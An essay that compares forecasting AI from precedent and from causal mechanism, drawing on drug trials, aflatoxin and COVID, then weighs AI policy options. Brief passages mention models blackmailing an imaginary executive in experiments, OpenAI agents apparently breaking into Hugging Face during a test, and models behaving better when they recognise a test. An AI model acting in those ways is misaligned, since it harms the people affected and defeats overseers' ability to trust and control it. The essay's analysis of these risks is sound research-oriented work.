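The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65. When doctors started prescribing it routinely, it killed a significant number of elderly patients. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that doctors should have suspected the danger, because the liver breaks the drug down and frail old people's livers work less well. Considering this mechanism would have given doctors a reason to worry that the trials alone did not.

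Economists know a more general version of this problem as the Lucas critique. A statistical model built on data from one policy may predict the economy well in the short term, then fail when the government changes that policy, because people change how they make decisions. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this kind of policy change "structure-altering", according to *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), a review of Steel's book on extrapolation.

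Alexander makes a similar point about AI in his reply for the AI Futures Project. He imagines a world that has only ever contained tree shrews, where Mozart will arrive in a few years. The most important thing to say about Mozart would be that he is more intelligent than a tree shrew, even though intelligence is hard to define. A careful study of past tree shrews would be a poor guide to what he would do.

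Alexander is right about that, but a forecaster among the tree shrews might have worked out that something very different was coming without being able to predict *Don Giovanni*. Reasoning about causes is often better at showing that a precedent no longer applies than at showing what will happen instead.

### One system in three reference classes

To forecast from precedent, you first have to decide which past cases are similar enough to count. For example, a forecaster might ask whether companies will stay in control of the AI agents they use if those agents can do any office job as well as a good human employee.

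If the agent belongs with electricity, computers and the internet, the record is excellent, since none of them tried to escape anyone's control. If it belongs with newly hired employees, most employees do what they are asked and a few steal, which companies can manage with audits and passwords. But the agent might belong with more capable newcomers, such as a predator that reaches an island where the animals have never met one, and in those cases the animals already there often fare very badly.

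An AI agent is a product, but it also does an employee's work and may become more capable than the people around it. We can't determine which of these resemblances matters by counting past cases, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

The difficulty of choosing a reference class isn't unique to AI. Forecasters can also classify a Greek exit from the eurozone in different ways. Philip Tetlock still defends using reference classes, even for surprises like the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss his view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but think extinction from AI is too unlike past events for reference classes to work.

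Choosing a narrower class of precedents usually makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them, and a small class is nearly useless for estimating rare events. Suppose someone cites electricity, computers and the internet as evidence that AI will stay under control, because all three did. Even if each such technology had a 63% chance of escaping control, there would be a 5% chance that all three stayed under control. Lowering that 63% to 3% by the same test would take about a hundred technologies that all stayed under control, and finding that many would mean including ones like the dishwasher, which have little in common with AI.

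A reference class of three technologies is more informative about typical outcomes than about rare ones. If three technologies each took decades to change the economy, it would be surprising for a fourth of the same kind to do so in two years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also contains a good test for a reference class. A forecast from past cases will be accurate to the degree that the process behind them resembles the one behind the new case. Applying this test requires some idea of what those processes are, so even a forecast from precedent needs some evidence about causes.

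### Rats, mice and people

Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) examines how scientists can justify applying a causal finding from one population to another that may differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that some moulds produce. Rats and mice differ sharply in how readily it gives them cancer, so they provide conflicting precedents for its effect on people.

Researchers settled this by comparing how each species processes the poison. Rats, mice and people all first convert it into the same substance. Mice then make that substance harmless very efficiently, while rats and people don't, so the rat is a better guide to people than the mouse.

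Steel calls this method comparative process tracing. You learn how a cause works in the population you have studied, then check the new population only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. You still need evidence that similar causes operate in both.

*Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine* (Williamson 2019) describes two decisions by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) that show why evidence of mechanism matters. D-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but a crucial step involves a protein that only male rats have, so IARC did not extend the finding to people. IARC had no studies that measured both human exposure to benzo[a]pyrene and cancer. It still concluded that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in people, because it had excellent evidence that the substance acts in people much as it does in animals.

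Social programmes can fail for the same reason. A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu provided extra food for young children, advice for their mothers and other services. Severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children under two. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Howick and colleagues think that children's bodies probably worked in much the same way in both places, but that their families worked differently. In rural Bangladesh, men did the shopping and the mother-in-law was in charge of many households, so the mothers who received the advice often didn't make the decisions. Families also gave some of the children's extra food to other members.

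Reorganisation is the stage most likely to differ for AI, because a capable enough AI system could do much of that work itself. Asking firms what is delaying their reorganisation, and whether AI is shortening those delays, would therefore be a better test of the precedent than more research on the history of the dynamo.

Pessimists also have to extrapolate, from experiments to real use. In the laboratory, St John's wort, a herbal remedy, stimulates enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids. Yet in Howick and colleagues' example, a clinical study suggested that it didn't lower the level of certain steroids in people, presumably because something else in the body compensated. Similarly, the blackmail experiments show that a model can blackmail an imaginary executive, but many other things in a real company might prevent the blackmail or make it worse.

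Steel's approach faces a difficulty he calls the extrapolator's circle. If researchers have to study people to find out whether rats are a good guide to people, they might as well study only people. Steel answers that they only need to check a few critical stages. Howick and colleagues don't think this escapes the circle, because the comparison that favoured the rat relied on human studies, which they argue make the rat studies redundant.

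That seems too strong. Knowing how human cells process aflatoxin doesn't establish that people who eat it get cancer, and the rat studies supply some of the missing evidence. But the objection is more serious for AI, because researchers had human cells to examine, while nobody can examine a superhuman AI system at any stage. The best anyone can do is check whether the differences that matter are growing with each new generation of systems.

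### Growthers and base-raters

In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen divided people arguing about the new coronavirus into two camps in *The coronavirus debate is splitting into two broad camps* (2020), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. The "growthers" expected cases to keep multiplying, while the "base-raters" started by asking how often such disasters had happened before. Cowen later dismissed existential risk from AI as a distant possibility.

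Some scientists estimated that cases were doubling about every seven days, according to his column, Bloomberg Opinion's *How fast will the new coronavirus spread*. From 100 cases, that rate gives:

- 12,800 cases after seven weeks
- 102,400 after ten weeks
- about 105 million after twenty weeks

If a country's hospitals could cope with 100,000 cases, they would still look fairly quiet three weeks before they filled up. The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. If cases doubled every fourteen days instead, there would be only 3,200 after ten weeks. Growthers knew the doubling had to stop eventually, as people became immune or stayed away from crowds, but they thought it might overwhelm the hospitals first.

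Base-raters could point out that SARS and Ebola had largely petered out, and that the last big flu pandemics Cowen mentioned were in 1957 and 1968. They accepted that cases were growing exponentially but doubted the worst predictions, even when they couldn't say exactly why. Cowen noted that Tetlock's research gave them some support, because most of the world doesn't change very quickly most of the time. But base rates had been no help in foreseeing the 2008 financial crisis. He didn't choose a side, though he admitted his concerns were rising.

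The growthers were right, and COVID-19 went on to kill millions of people. Almost three weeks after the column, Kling remarked in *Some recommendations* that there were still base-raters around.

But this doesn't mean growthers are generally right. Someone who extended the early curves for SARS or Ebola would have predicted disasters that never came. If ten outbreaks begin by doubling every week and nine fizzle out, the base-rater will be right about those nine but wrong about the one that matters most.

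To do better than either camp, a forecaster had to ask why the earlier outbreaks had stopped. People with SARS mostly became infectious after they fell ill, so doctors could find and isolate them, but people with COVID-19 could pass it on before they had symptoms. Steel recommends this kind of comparison, which looks for a difference at the stage where people had stopped the earlier disease.

Rising AI test scores are a bit like the early case counts. They show that something is growing quickly, but not what would stop it or how much harm it would do first. Unlike AI forecasters, the growthers could also find out within weeks whether they were right, because new case counts arrived every day.

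### The heart drugs

Doctors made the opposite mistake with heart patients in the 1980s. After a heart attack, some people have early extra heartbeats, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress the extra beats, so it seemed that they would save lives. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* notes that doctors prescribed drugs of this class without verified evidence that they reduced sudden deaths.

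Researchers eventually checked in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. They recruited 2,309 patients and tried them on these two drugs or a third one. In 1,727 of the patients, a drug successfully suppressed the extra beats. The researchers then randomly assigned those patients either to a drug or to a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

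| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were about two and a half times as likely to die, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated.

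The doctors were right that the extra beats predicted sudden death and that the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs also affected the heart in some other way, and in 1991 the researchers still didn't know how.

A relevant precedent existed, but doctors couldn't see it. In a 1980 trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, nine of the 49 patients who took it died, compared with one on placebo. The investigators put this down to chance. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, they didn't publish the results until 1993, when they admitted that earlier publication might have given some warning. Precedent is only as good as the record of past cases, and for AI that record depends partly on which incidents companies disclose.

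Howick uses the case to argue that statistical evidence is better than reasoning about mechanisms. But *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a reply from another scholar, Holman, who thinks the case shows the influence of drug companies' money and doesn't justify a general preference for statistics. If Holman is right, the drugs became popular partly because companies profited from a weak argument. That is a reason to ask who benefits from an argument, but only a weak reason to distrust good arguments about causes.

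Doctors also went on to apply the trial's result too broadly, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. The trial's patients had had heart attacks, but doctors applied the result to patients with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. The original researchers had said in 1989 that they didn't know whether the result applied to other patients.

Carlsmith's argument could be wrong in the way the doctors were, since each step may be plausible while something outside the argument changes the result. The argument for control has the same weakness. Misbehaviour in tests is a warning sign, as the extra heartbeats were, and if training has mainly taught a model to recognise tests, the company will have removed the sign without removing the danger.

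### The Russo–Williamson thesis

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson think medicine needs both kinds of evidence. They proposed what people now call the Russo–Williamson thesis in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). It holds that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally have to establish two things:

1. The supposed cause and effect are correlated, after allowing for other factors that might explain the correlation.
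2. Some mechanism leads from the cause to the effect and can account for the correlation.

A correlation alone may be due to chance or an unmeasured factor, while a mechanism alone may be too weak to matter or may be cancelled out by another mechanism. In Williamson's example, the largest study of mobile phones and cancer found a correlation between very heavy use and certain cancers, and another large study had similar results. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, so IARC didn't consider it established that phones cause cancer.

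By this standard, doctors shouldn't have regarded the heart drugs as proven. They had a mechanism and knew that extra beats were correlated with death, but nobody had shown that patients who took the drugs lived longer.

The philosopher Alex Broadbent objects that discovering mechanisms is "a good goal, but a lousy method". It would be good to know how a drug works, but researchers shouldn't need to know that before concluding that it does. The heart trial supports him, because by 1989 the researchers had convincing evidence that the drugs were killing people but no idea how. If the thesis required a detailed explanation, they would have had to keep an open mind about whether the drugs were to blame.

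Williamson replies that researchers only have to establish that some mechanism exists, and that a good enough trial can do this by itself. This answers the objection but makes the thesis less demanding. If one trial can satisfy both requirements, asking for a mechanism adds little whenever a good trial is available. Illari (2011) argues in *Mechanistic evidence* that the thesis is ambiguous, partly about how much evidence of a mechanism it requires, and that it is true on some readings and false on others.

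The thesis is more useful where nobody can run a good trial, as in most of the dispute about AI. Jones and colleagues point out that studies of correlations and studies of mechanisms tend to go wrong in different ways, so researchers can use each to catch errors in the other. The forecast that AI will spread slowly has some evidence of both kinds, because several technologies have spread slowly and historians know some of the reasons. The forecast of catastrophe has a proposed mechanism but no past cases. The forecast that people will control much stronger AI is in nearly the same position, because people have tested its proposed mechanism only on weaker systems.

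### How much depends on the classification

Suppose a forecaster thinks slow change has a probability of 0.9 if AI belongs with past technologies, and 0.3 if it doesn't. Let *c* be her confidence that it belongs with them. Her overall probability of slow change is

0.9*c* + 0.3(1 − *c*) = 0.3 + 0.6*c*

If she is 90% confident in the classification, she gives slow change a probability of 0.84, about five times that of the alternative. If she is only 50% confident, the same history leads her to a probability of 0.60, one and a half times that of the alternative.

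Reading more history might improve her figure of 0.9, but she can't use it to set *c*. When she puts AI in the same class as electricity, she is making a claim about mechanism, namely that the causes that slowed electricity also operate on AI. Anyone who relies only on precedent has already made such a claim, usually without defending it.

New evidence about AI can change *c*, though perhaps not by much. Say *c* starts at 50%. She thinks the modest adoption so far had a 90% chance if AI belongs with past technologies and a 60% chance if it doesn't, because even people who expect explosive change mostly expect it to start slowly. *c* should then rise to 60%, and her probability of slow change should rise from 60% to 66%.

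The classification matters even more for rare disasters. Suppose, also with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1% if AI belongs with past technologies and 20% if it doesn't. Someone who is 90% confident that it belongs should put the overall risk at about 2.1%, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that she is wrong. At 50% confidence, the risk is about 10%. She could therefore be right to rely on precedent for the most likely outcome and still learn very little from it about the worst outcomes.

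### When precedent earns more credit

Precedent deserves more credit than mechanism when there are many past cases, whoever collected them didn't choose them for how they turned out, and there is evidence that the same causes still operate, especially at the stage where the new case is most likely to differ. Precedent is also more reliable for common outcomes than for rare ones.

By that standard, precedent is the better guide to how quickly ordinary firms will change over the next few years. There are only a few earlier technologies to go by, but firms still face some of the same delays, and surveys can show whether those delays are shrinking. Precedent is a weaker guide to AI companies, which face fewer of them.

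Precedents for regulation deserve some credit where people can see the harm and survive it, but less than Narayanan and Kapoor give them, because the two cite only successes. Neither optimists nor pessimists have much historical evidence for their views on controlling AI systems much more capable than people.

In that last case, the forecast from mechanism still needs evidence of its own. A doctor who realised that the benoxaprofen trials didn't apply to her elderly patients would have had good reason to worry, but she wouldn't have known how many of them the drug would kill. Similarly, someone who decides that electricity is the wrong comparison for AI should take a wider range of outcomes seriously, including very bad ones, but needs evidence for Carlsmith's premises before concluding that a catastrophe is likely.

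## What follows for policy if both forecasts are uncertain

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone has that evidence. Even if both forecasts were equally uncertain, the right policy wouldn't have to treat them equally. Someone who finds a mushroom in the woods and has no more reason to think it poisonous than safe should still leave it alone, because eating it could destroy her liver and leaving it only means missing a snack. If she were starving, eating it might be the better choice, even though the mushroom would be just as likely to be poisonous.

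### Reasons the public can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the two forecasts deserve unequal treatment, but they are stricter with the pessimists. Their main argument, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is that a liberal democracy can't legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability owes people an explanation, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. The people and companies who benefit from these models would lose them because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated.

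In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence that people care whether the state has convincing grounds for regulating AI. A California AI safety bill brought its opponents together in 2024. Some were companies protecting their own interests, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the others thought the state was exceeding its authority on unconvincing grounds.

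The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) argues that a government needs a stronger justification for intervening if it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who wouldn't be directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The paper rates voluntary testing before a model's release as a fairly mild intervention. Licences that gave the government lasting authority over which models companies can release would be a much stronger one.

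One reply is that declining to act relies on a forecast too. A government that lets companies build ever more powerful systems is assuming that people can control them, which reasonable people also reject. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked what would happen if a spaceship full of giant aliens landed. Nobody would have the data to estimate the probability of doom, but people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the public until somebody understood them better.

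A more ordinary case is a man who stores dynamite in a terraced house. He can reasonably reject the belief that it will explode, and his neighbours the belief that it won't. The legitimacy principle doesn't settle whose objection should win. Most people would side with the neighbours, because he is putting them at risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that AI companies are more like a shop that sells fertiliser, which a few customers might turn into bombs. The comparison is fair for misuse, the main subject of their 2026 essay, but misalignment doesn't require a criminal customer. OpenAI itself was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a rule about how companies test their own agents would restrict the people responsible for the harm. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, such a rule needs less justification than a ban on open models.

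The legitimacy argument also rules out too much if we treat it as absolute. In early March 2020, reasonable people still disagreed about how far the coronavirus would spread. A government would have been right to cancel large gatherings then, even though this would have limited people's freedom on the basis of a contested forecast. It makes more sense to treat the loss of freedom as a serious harm and weigh it against the other harms.

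### The decision threshold

Suppose a government must either restrict AI or leave it alone. If AI turns out to be normal, restriction causes a loss of *C*, mostly in missed benefits. If AI turns out to be dangerous, inaction causes a loss of *L*. For simplicity, assume that restriction always prevents the disaster and that a correct choice causes no loss.

Let *p* now be the probability that AI is dangerous. Restriction has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, and inaction has an expected cost of *pL*. Restriction is therefore worthwhile when

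*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If *C* is $100 billion and *L* is $1.9 trillion, the threshold is 100/2,000, or 5%. A government could be 90% sure that AI is normal and still be right to restrict it. If the two mistakes were equally costly, the threshold would be 50%.

Narayanan and Kapoor say it's unclear how to put a number on the cost of violating the legitimacy principle. Any number would be added to *C*. If people valued their lost freedom at another $100 billion, the threshold would rise to about 9.5%.

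They reject this kind of calculation because they think nobody has a sound basis for *p* and because the effects of each policy are so uncertain. But a government that accepts these costs and doesn't restrict AI is acting as if *p* were below 5%, even if it never writes down a number. Another AI Snake Oil reader made the same point, that any choice about which risks to prioritise reflects a judgement about how likely they are.

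The formula can also show when a disagreement doesn't matter. If one adviser puts *p* at 10% and another at 0.4%, a threshold of 5% means that only the first favours restriction. If the threshold is 50%, neither does, and the government needn't work out who is right.

### When restriction fails or backfires

Real restrictions don't always work. If restriction prevents only a share *e* of the disasters that would otherwise happen, after subtracting any that it causes, the threshold becomes *C*/(*C* + *eL*). With the same values of *C* and *L*, this gives:

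| Disasters prevented per 100, minus any caused | Probability of danger needed to justify restriction |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5% |
| 50 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 5 | 51% |
| 0 or fewer | No probability is high enough |

Narayanan and Kapoor think many restrictions belong in the last row. They mainly criticise nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and organisations can get powerful AI, for example by requiring licences to build powerful models or banning open ones.

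They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The techniques for building AI, however, are widely known, and training keeps getting cheaper. In May 2026 they estimated that the best models were at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones, so they expect enforcement to become more and more intrusive.

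They also think that concentrating AI in a few companies creates new dangers. If most software relied on the same few models, a flaw in one would expose everything built on it, as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the world's dependence on Microsoft Windows. Defenders would lose access to tools for finding weaknesses, and only a few companies' researchers could study the best models closely.

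If a restriction makes disaster more likely, people who are very worried about disaster have more reason to oppose it. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, takes a similar position. It rejects the normal technology view but suggests that view's policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing such a dangerous technology can't risk slowing down its own defences.

However, most of these reasons concern misuse. For loss of control, the number of developers may matter more. If each of ten developers independently has a 2% chance of disastrously losing control of an AI system, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. With two developers, it is about 4%. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, but argue that it worsens AI risks in the long run. That is a forecast, so it needs the same kind of support they ask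 pessimists to provide.

A delay of a few months can also help a lot. Suppose hospitals need six months to fix the software flaws that a new model can find. If criminals get the model on the first day, the hospitals are exposed for six months. Delaying the criminals' access by four months cuts this to two. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this. They say testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

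### Very large losses

So far *L* has been $1.9 trillion, which is far too low for human extinction. Valuing eight billion lives at $1.25 million each would make *L* $10 quadrillion and reduce the original threshold to 0.001%. Also counting everyone who might be born in the future can make *L* almost arbitrarily large.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. One of their readers objected that many of the people most worried about AI think the risk is high, so they don't need that argument. The reader added that nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power station to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking.

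This reader is right that a small chance of a huge loss can justify precautions. But when *L* is enormous, the answer depends on quantities that nobody can estimate. Suppose *p* is 1% and *L* is $10 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $100 trillion. A restriction that reduces the risk by one part in a thousand is then worth $100 billion, just enough to cover its cost. If it instead increases the risk by the same amount, it does $100 billion of harm on top of its cost.

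To choose correctly, the government would need to know the effect of its policy to within about a tenth of a percent of the risk. Nobody can predict the effects of a licensing law that precisely, and people disagree even about whether such a law would raise or lower the risk. A larger *L* makes the choice more important, but it doesn't make the policy's effects easier to predict.

Uncertainty about both forecasts does not justify governments doing nothing, since the effects of doing nothing are just as uncertain. A policy looks better when there is good reason to think it reduces the risk at all.

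### What proof of safety could mean

Under the strong form of the symmetry reply, developers would have to prove that AI is safe, so governments could avoid estimating *p*. This has precedents. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aeroplane before it flies, as Lawfare noted in an article on a 2023 executive order, and passengers don't have to prove that the aeroplane is unsafe.

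This works because the aeroplane exists, engineers can test it, and it flies the same way whether or not an inspector is on board. But nobody can test an AI system that hasn't been built. If proof means showing that no future system could cause a catastrophe, the requirement amounts to a permanent ban, because nobody could show that. Requiring critics to prove the danger first has a similar fault, since the danger might only be conclusively proved by a catastrophe happening.

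A more workable version would require developers to justify one step at a time. Before training a more capable system, a company would have to show that its controls had worked on the previous one and say what results would make it stop. Before testing the new system's hacking skills, the company would have to show that the test environment could contain the system. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, so a check just before public release would have come too late.

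There is a limit to what testing can prove. If a system passes *n* independent trials without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it fails less than once in a million tasks, a developer would need about three million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and no number of passed trials would be enough if the system behaves better when it recognises a test. The developer would also need other evidence, for example that controls outside the system still work when testers make the system try to get around them.

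### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to focus on resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. The aim is to limit the damage when something goes wrong, and to make a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, less likely to cause harm at all. Marchant and Stevens contrast resilience with risk analysis and precaution, which depend on judging a technology's dangers in advance, and with liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards.

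Internet security is the main precedent. Computer worms did billions of dollars of damage. Companies built the lasting defence by improving their browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and paying people who reported flaws, not by restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws at a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and they ended up helping defenders more than attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this transition was painful, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

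They want to extend this kind of protection to places that lack it, such as hospitals, schools and power grids. Against biological attacks, they recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

In their original essay they sorted resilience policies into four groups:

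- **Protecting society in general:** support for the free press, fair labour markets and other foundations of democracy
- **Building capacity:** research on AI risks, technical experts in government, and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems
- **Preparing for harm:** early warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers
- **Spreading access and control:** open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one

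They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they expect them to help whatever happens with AI. The label is slightly too generous, since the policies cost money in every future. Suppose a $10 billion programme would reduce the damage from an AI disaster from $1.9 trillion to $900 billion. It pays for itself only if *p* is above 1%. But if the programme also stops ordinary hackers or natural epidemics, it may be worth funding even if *p* is zero.

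Such a programme would also weaken the case for restriction, because reducing *L* to $900 billion raises the original threshold from 5% to 10%. Optimists who dislike restrictions therefore have their own reason to fund resilience.

The fourth group of policies is different because, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede, it might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously while staying ready to change course. Governments can change course more easily on competition policy than on open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

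Governments also haven't invested much in resilience. It takes legislation, money and many agencies working together, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the US federal government isn't known for being good at this. A president can restrict a company much more easily. In practice, governments that don't restrict AI may do very little instead, so Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience relies on a forecast that governments will improve at something they have mostly done badly.

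Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well later. They would start with reporting requirements, secure ways for employees to disclose risks, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost, with little effect on innovation. They want governments to start now because capable institutions take a long time to build. Alexander similarly argues for early preparation in his reply for the AI Futures Project, pointing out that people now wish doctors had prescribed antibiotics more sparingly decades ago.

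The ability to regulate is useful only if someone uses it in time. An agency might fully understand the danger and still hesitate to stop a profitable company without conclusive evidence. Building the agency postpones the argument about how much evidence is enough to act, but officials will still need some idea of the answer.

### What the two sides agreed

In July 2025 Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Over two days the participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and couldn't find any. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, then brought the two teams together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025.

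The agreement depends on what they call strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until then. They also agree that AI won't be normal at all if developers build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. Neither side expected strong AGI before 2029. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't produce strong AGI in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time.

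They agreed on several points about policy:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe.
- Current AI systems shouldn't have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should check their models during and after training, and the law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers.
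- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the companies are doing.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The second point is close to a limited version of the strong form. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it may eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled. It adds that nobody is close to that level of assurance. A burden of proof is much easier to defend when it applies only to people who want to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons than when it applies to everyone who develops AI.

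The two sides found it easier to agree because their forecasts look much the same until strong AGI is near, and because most of the policies restrict companies very little. They still disagree about what happens after strong AGI is near, especially whether people could control it without aligning it.

Agreement between the two sides hasn't led to much federal action. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see any concrete steps on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, even though both sides wanted them.

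In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad people were researching them, but he still expected AI's large effects to take decades. After the Hugging Face attack, he and Kapoor conceded that control isn't a solved problem. The AI 2027 team moved its expected dates somewhat later between the scenario's publication and the joint article, then moved them slightly earlier by August 2026.

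In the Asterisk article, both teams said they were working on metrics that could show which future is coming. They didn't say what governments should do if those metrics start to point towards strong AGI.
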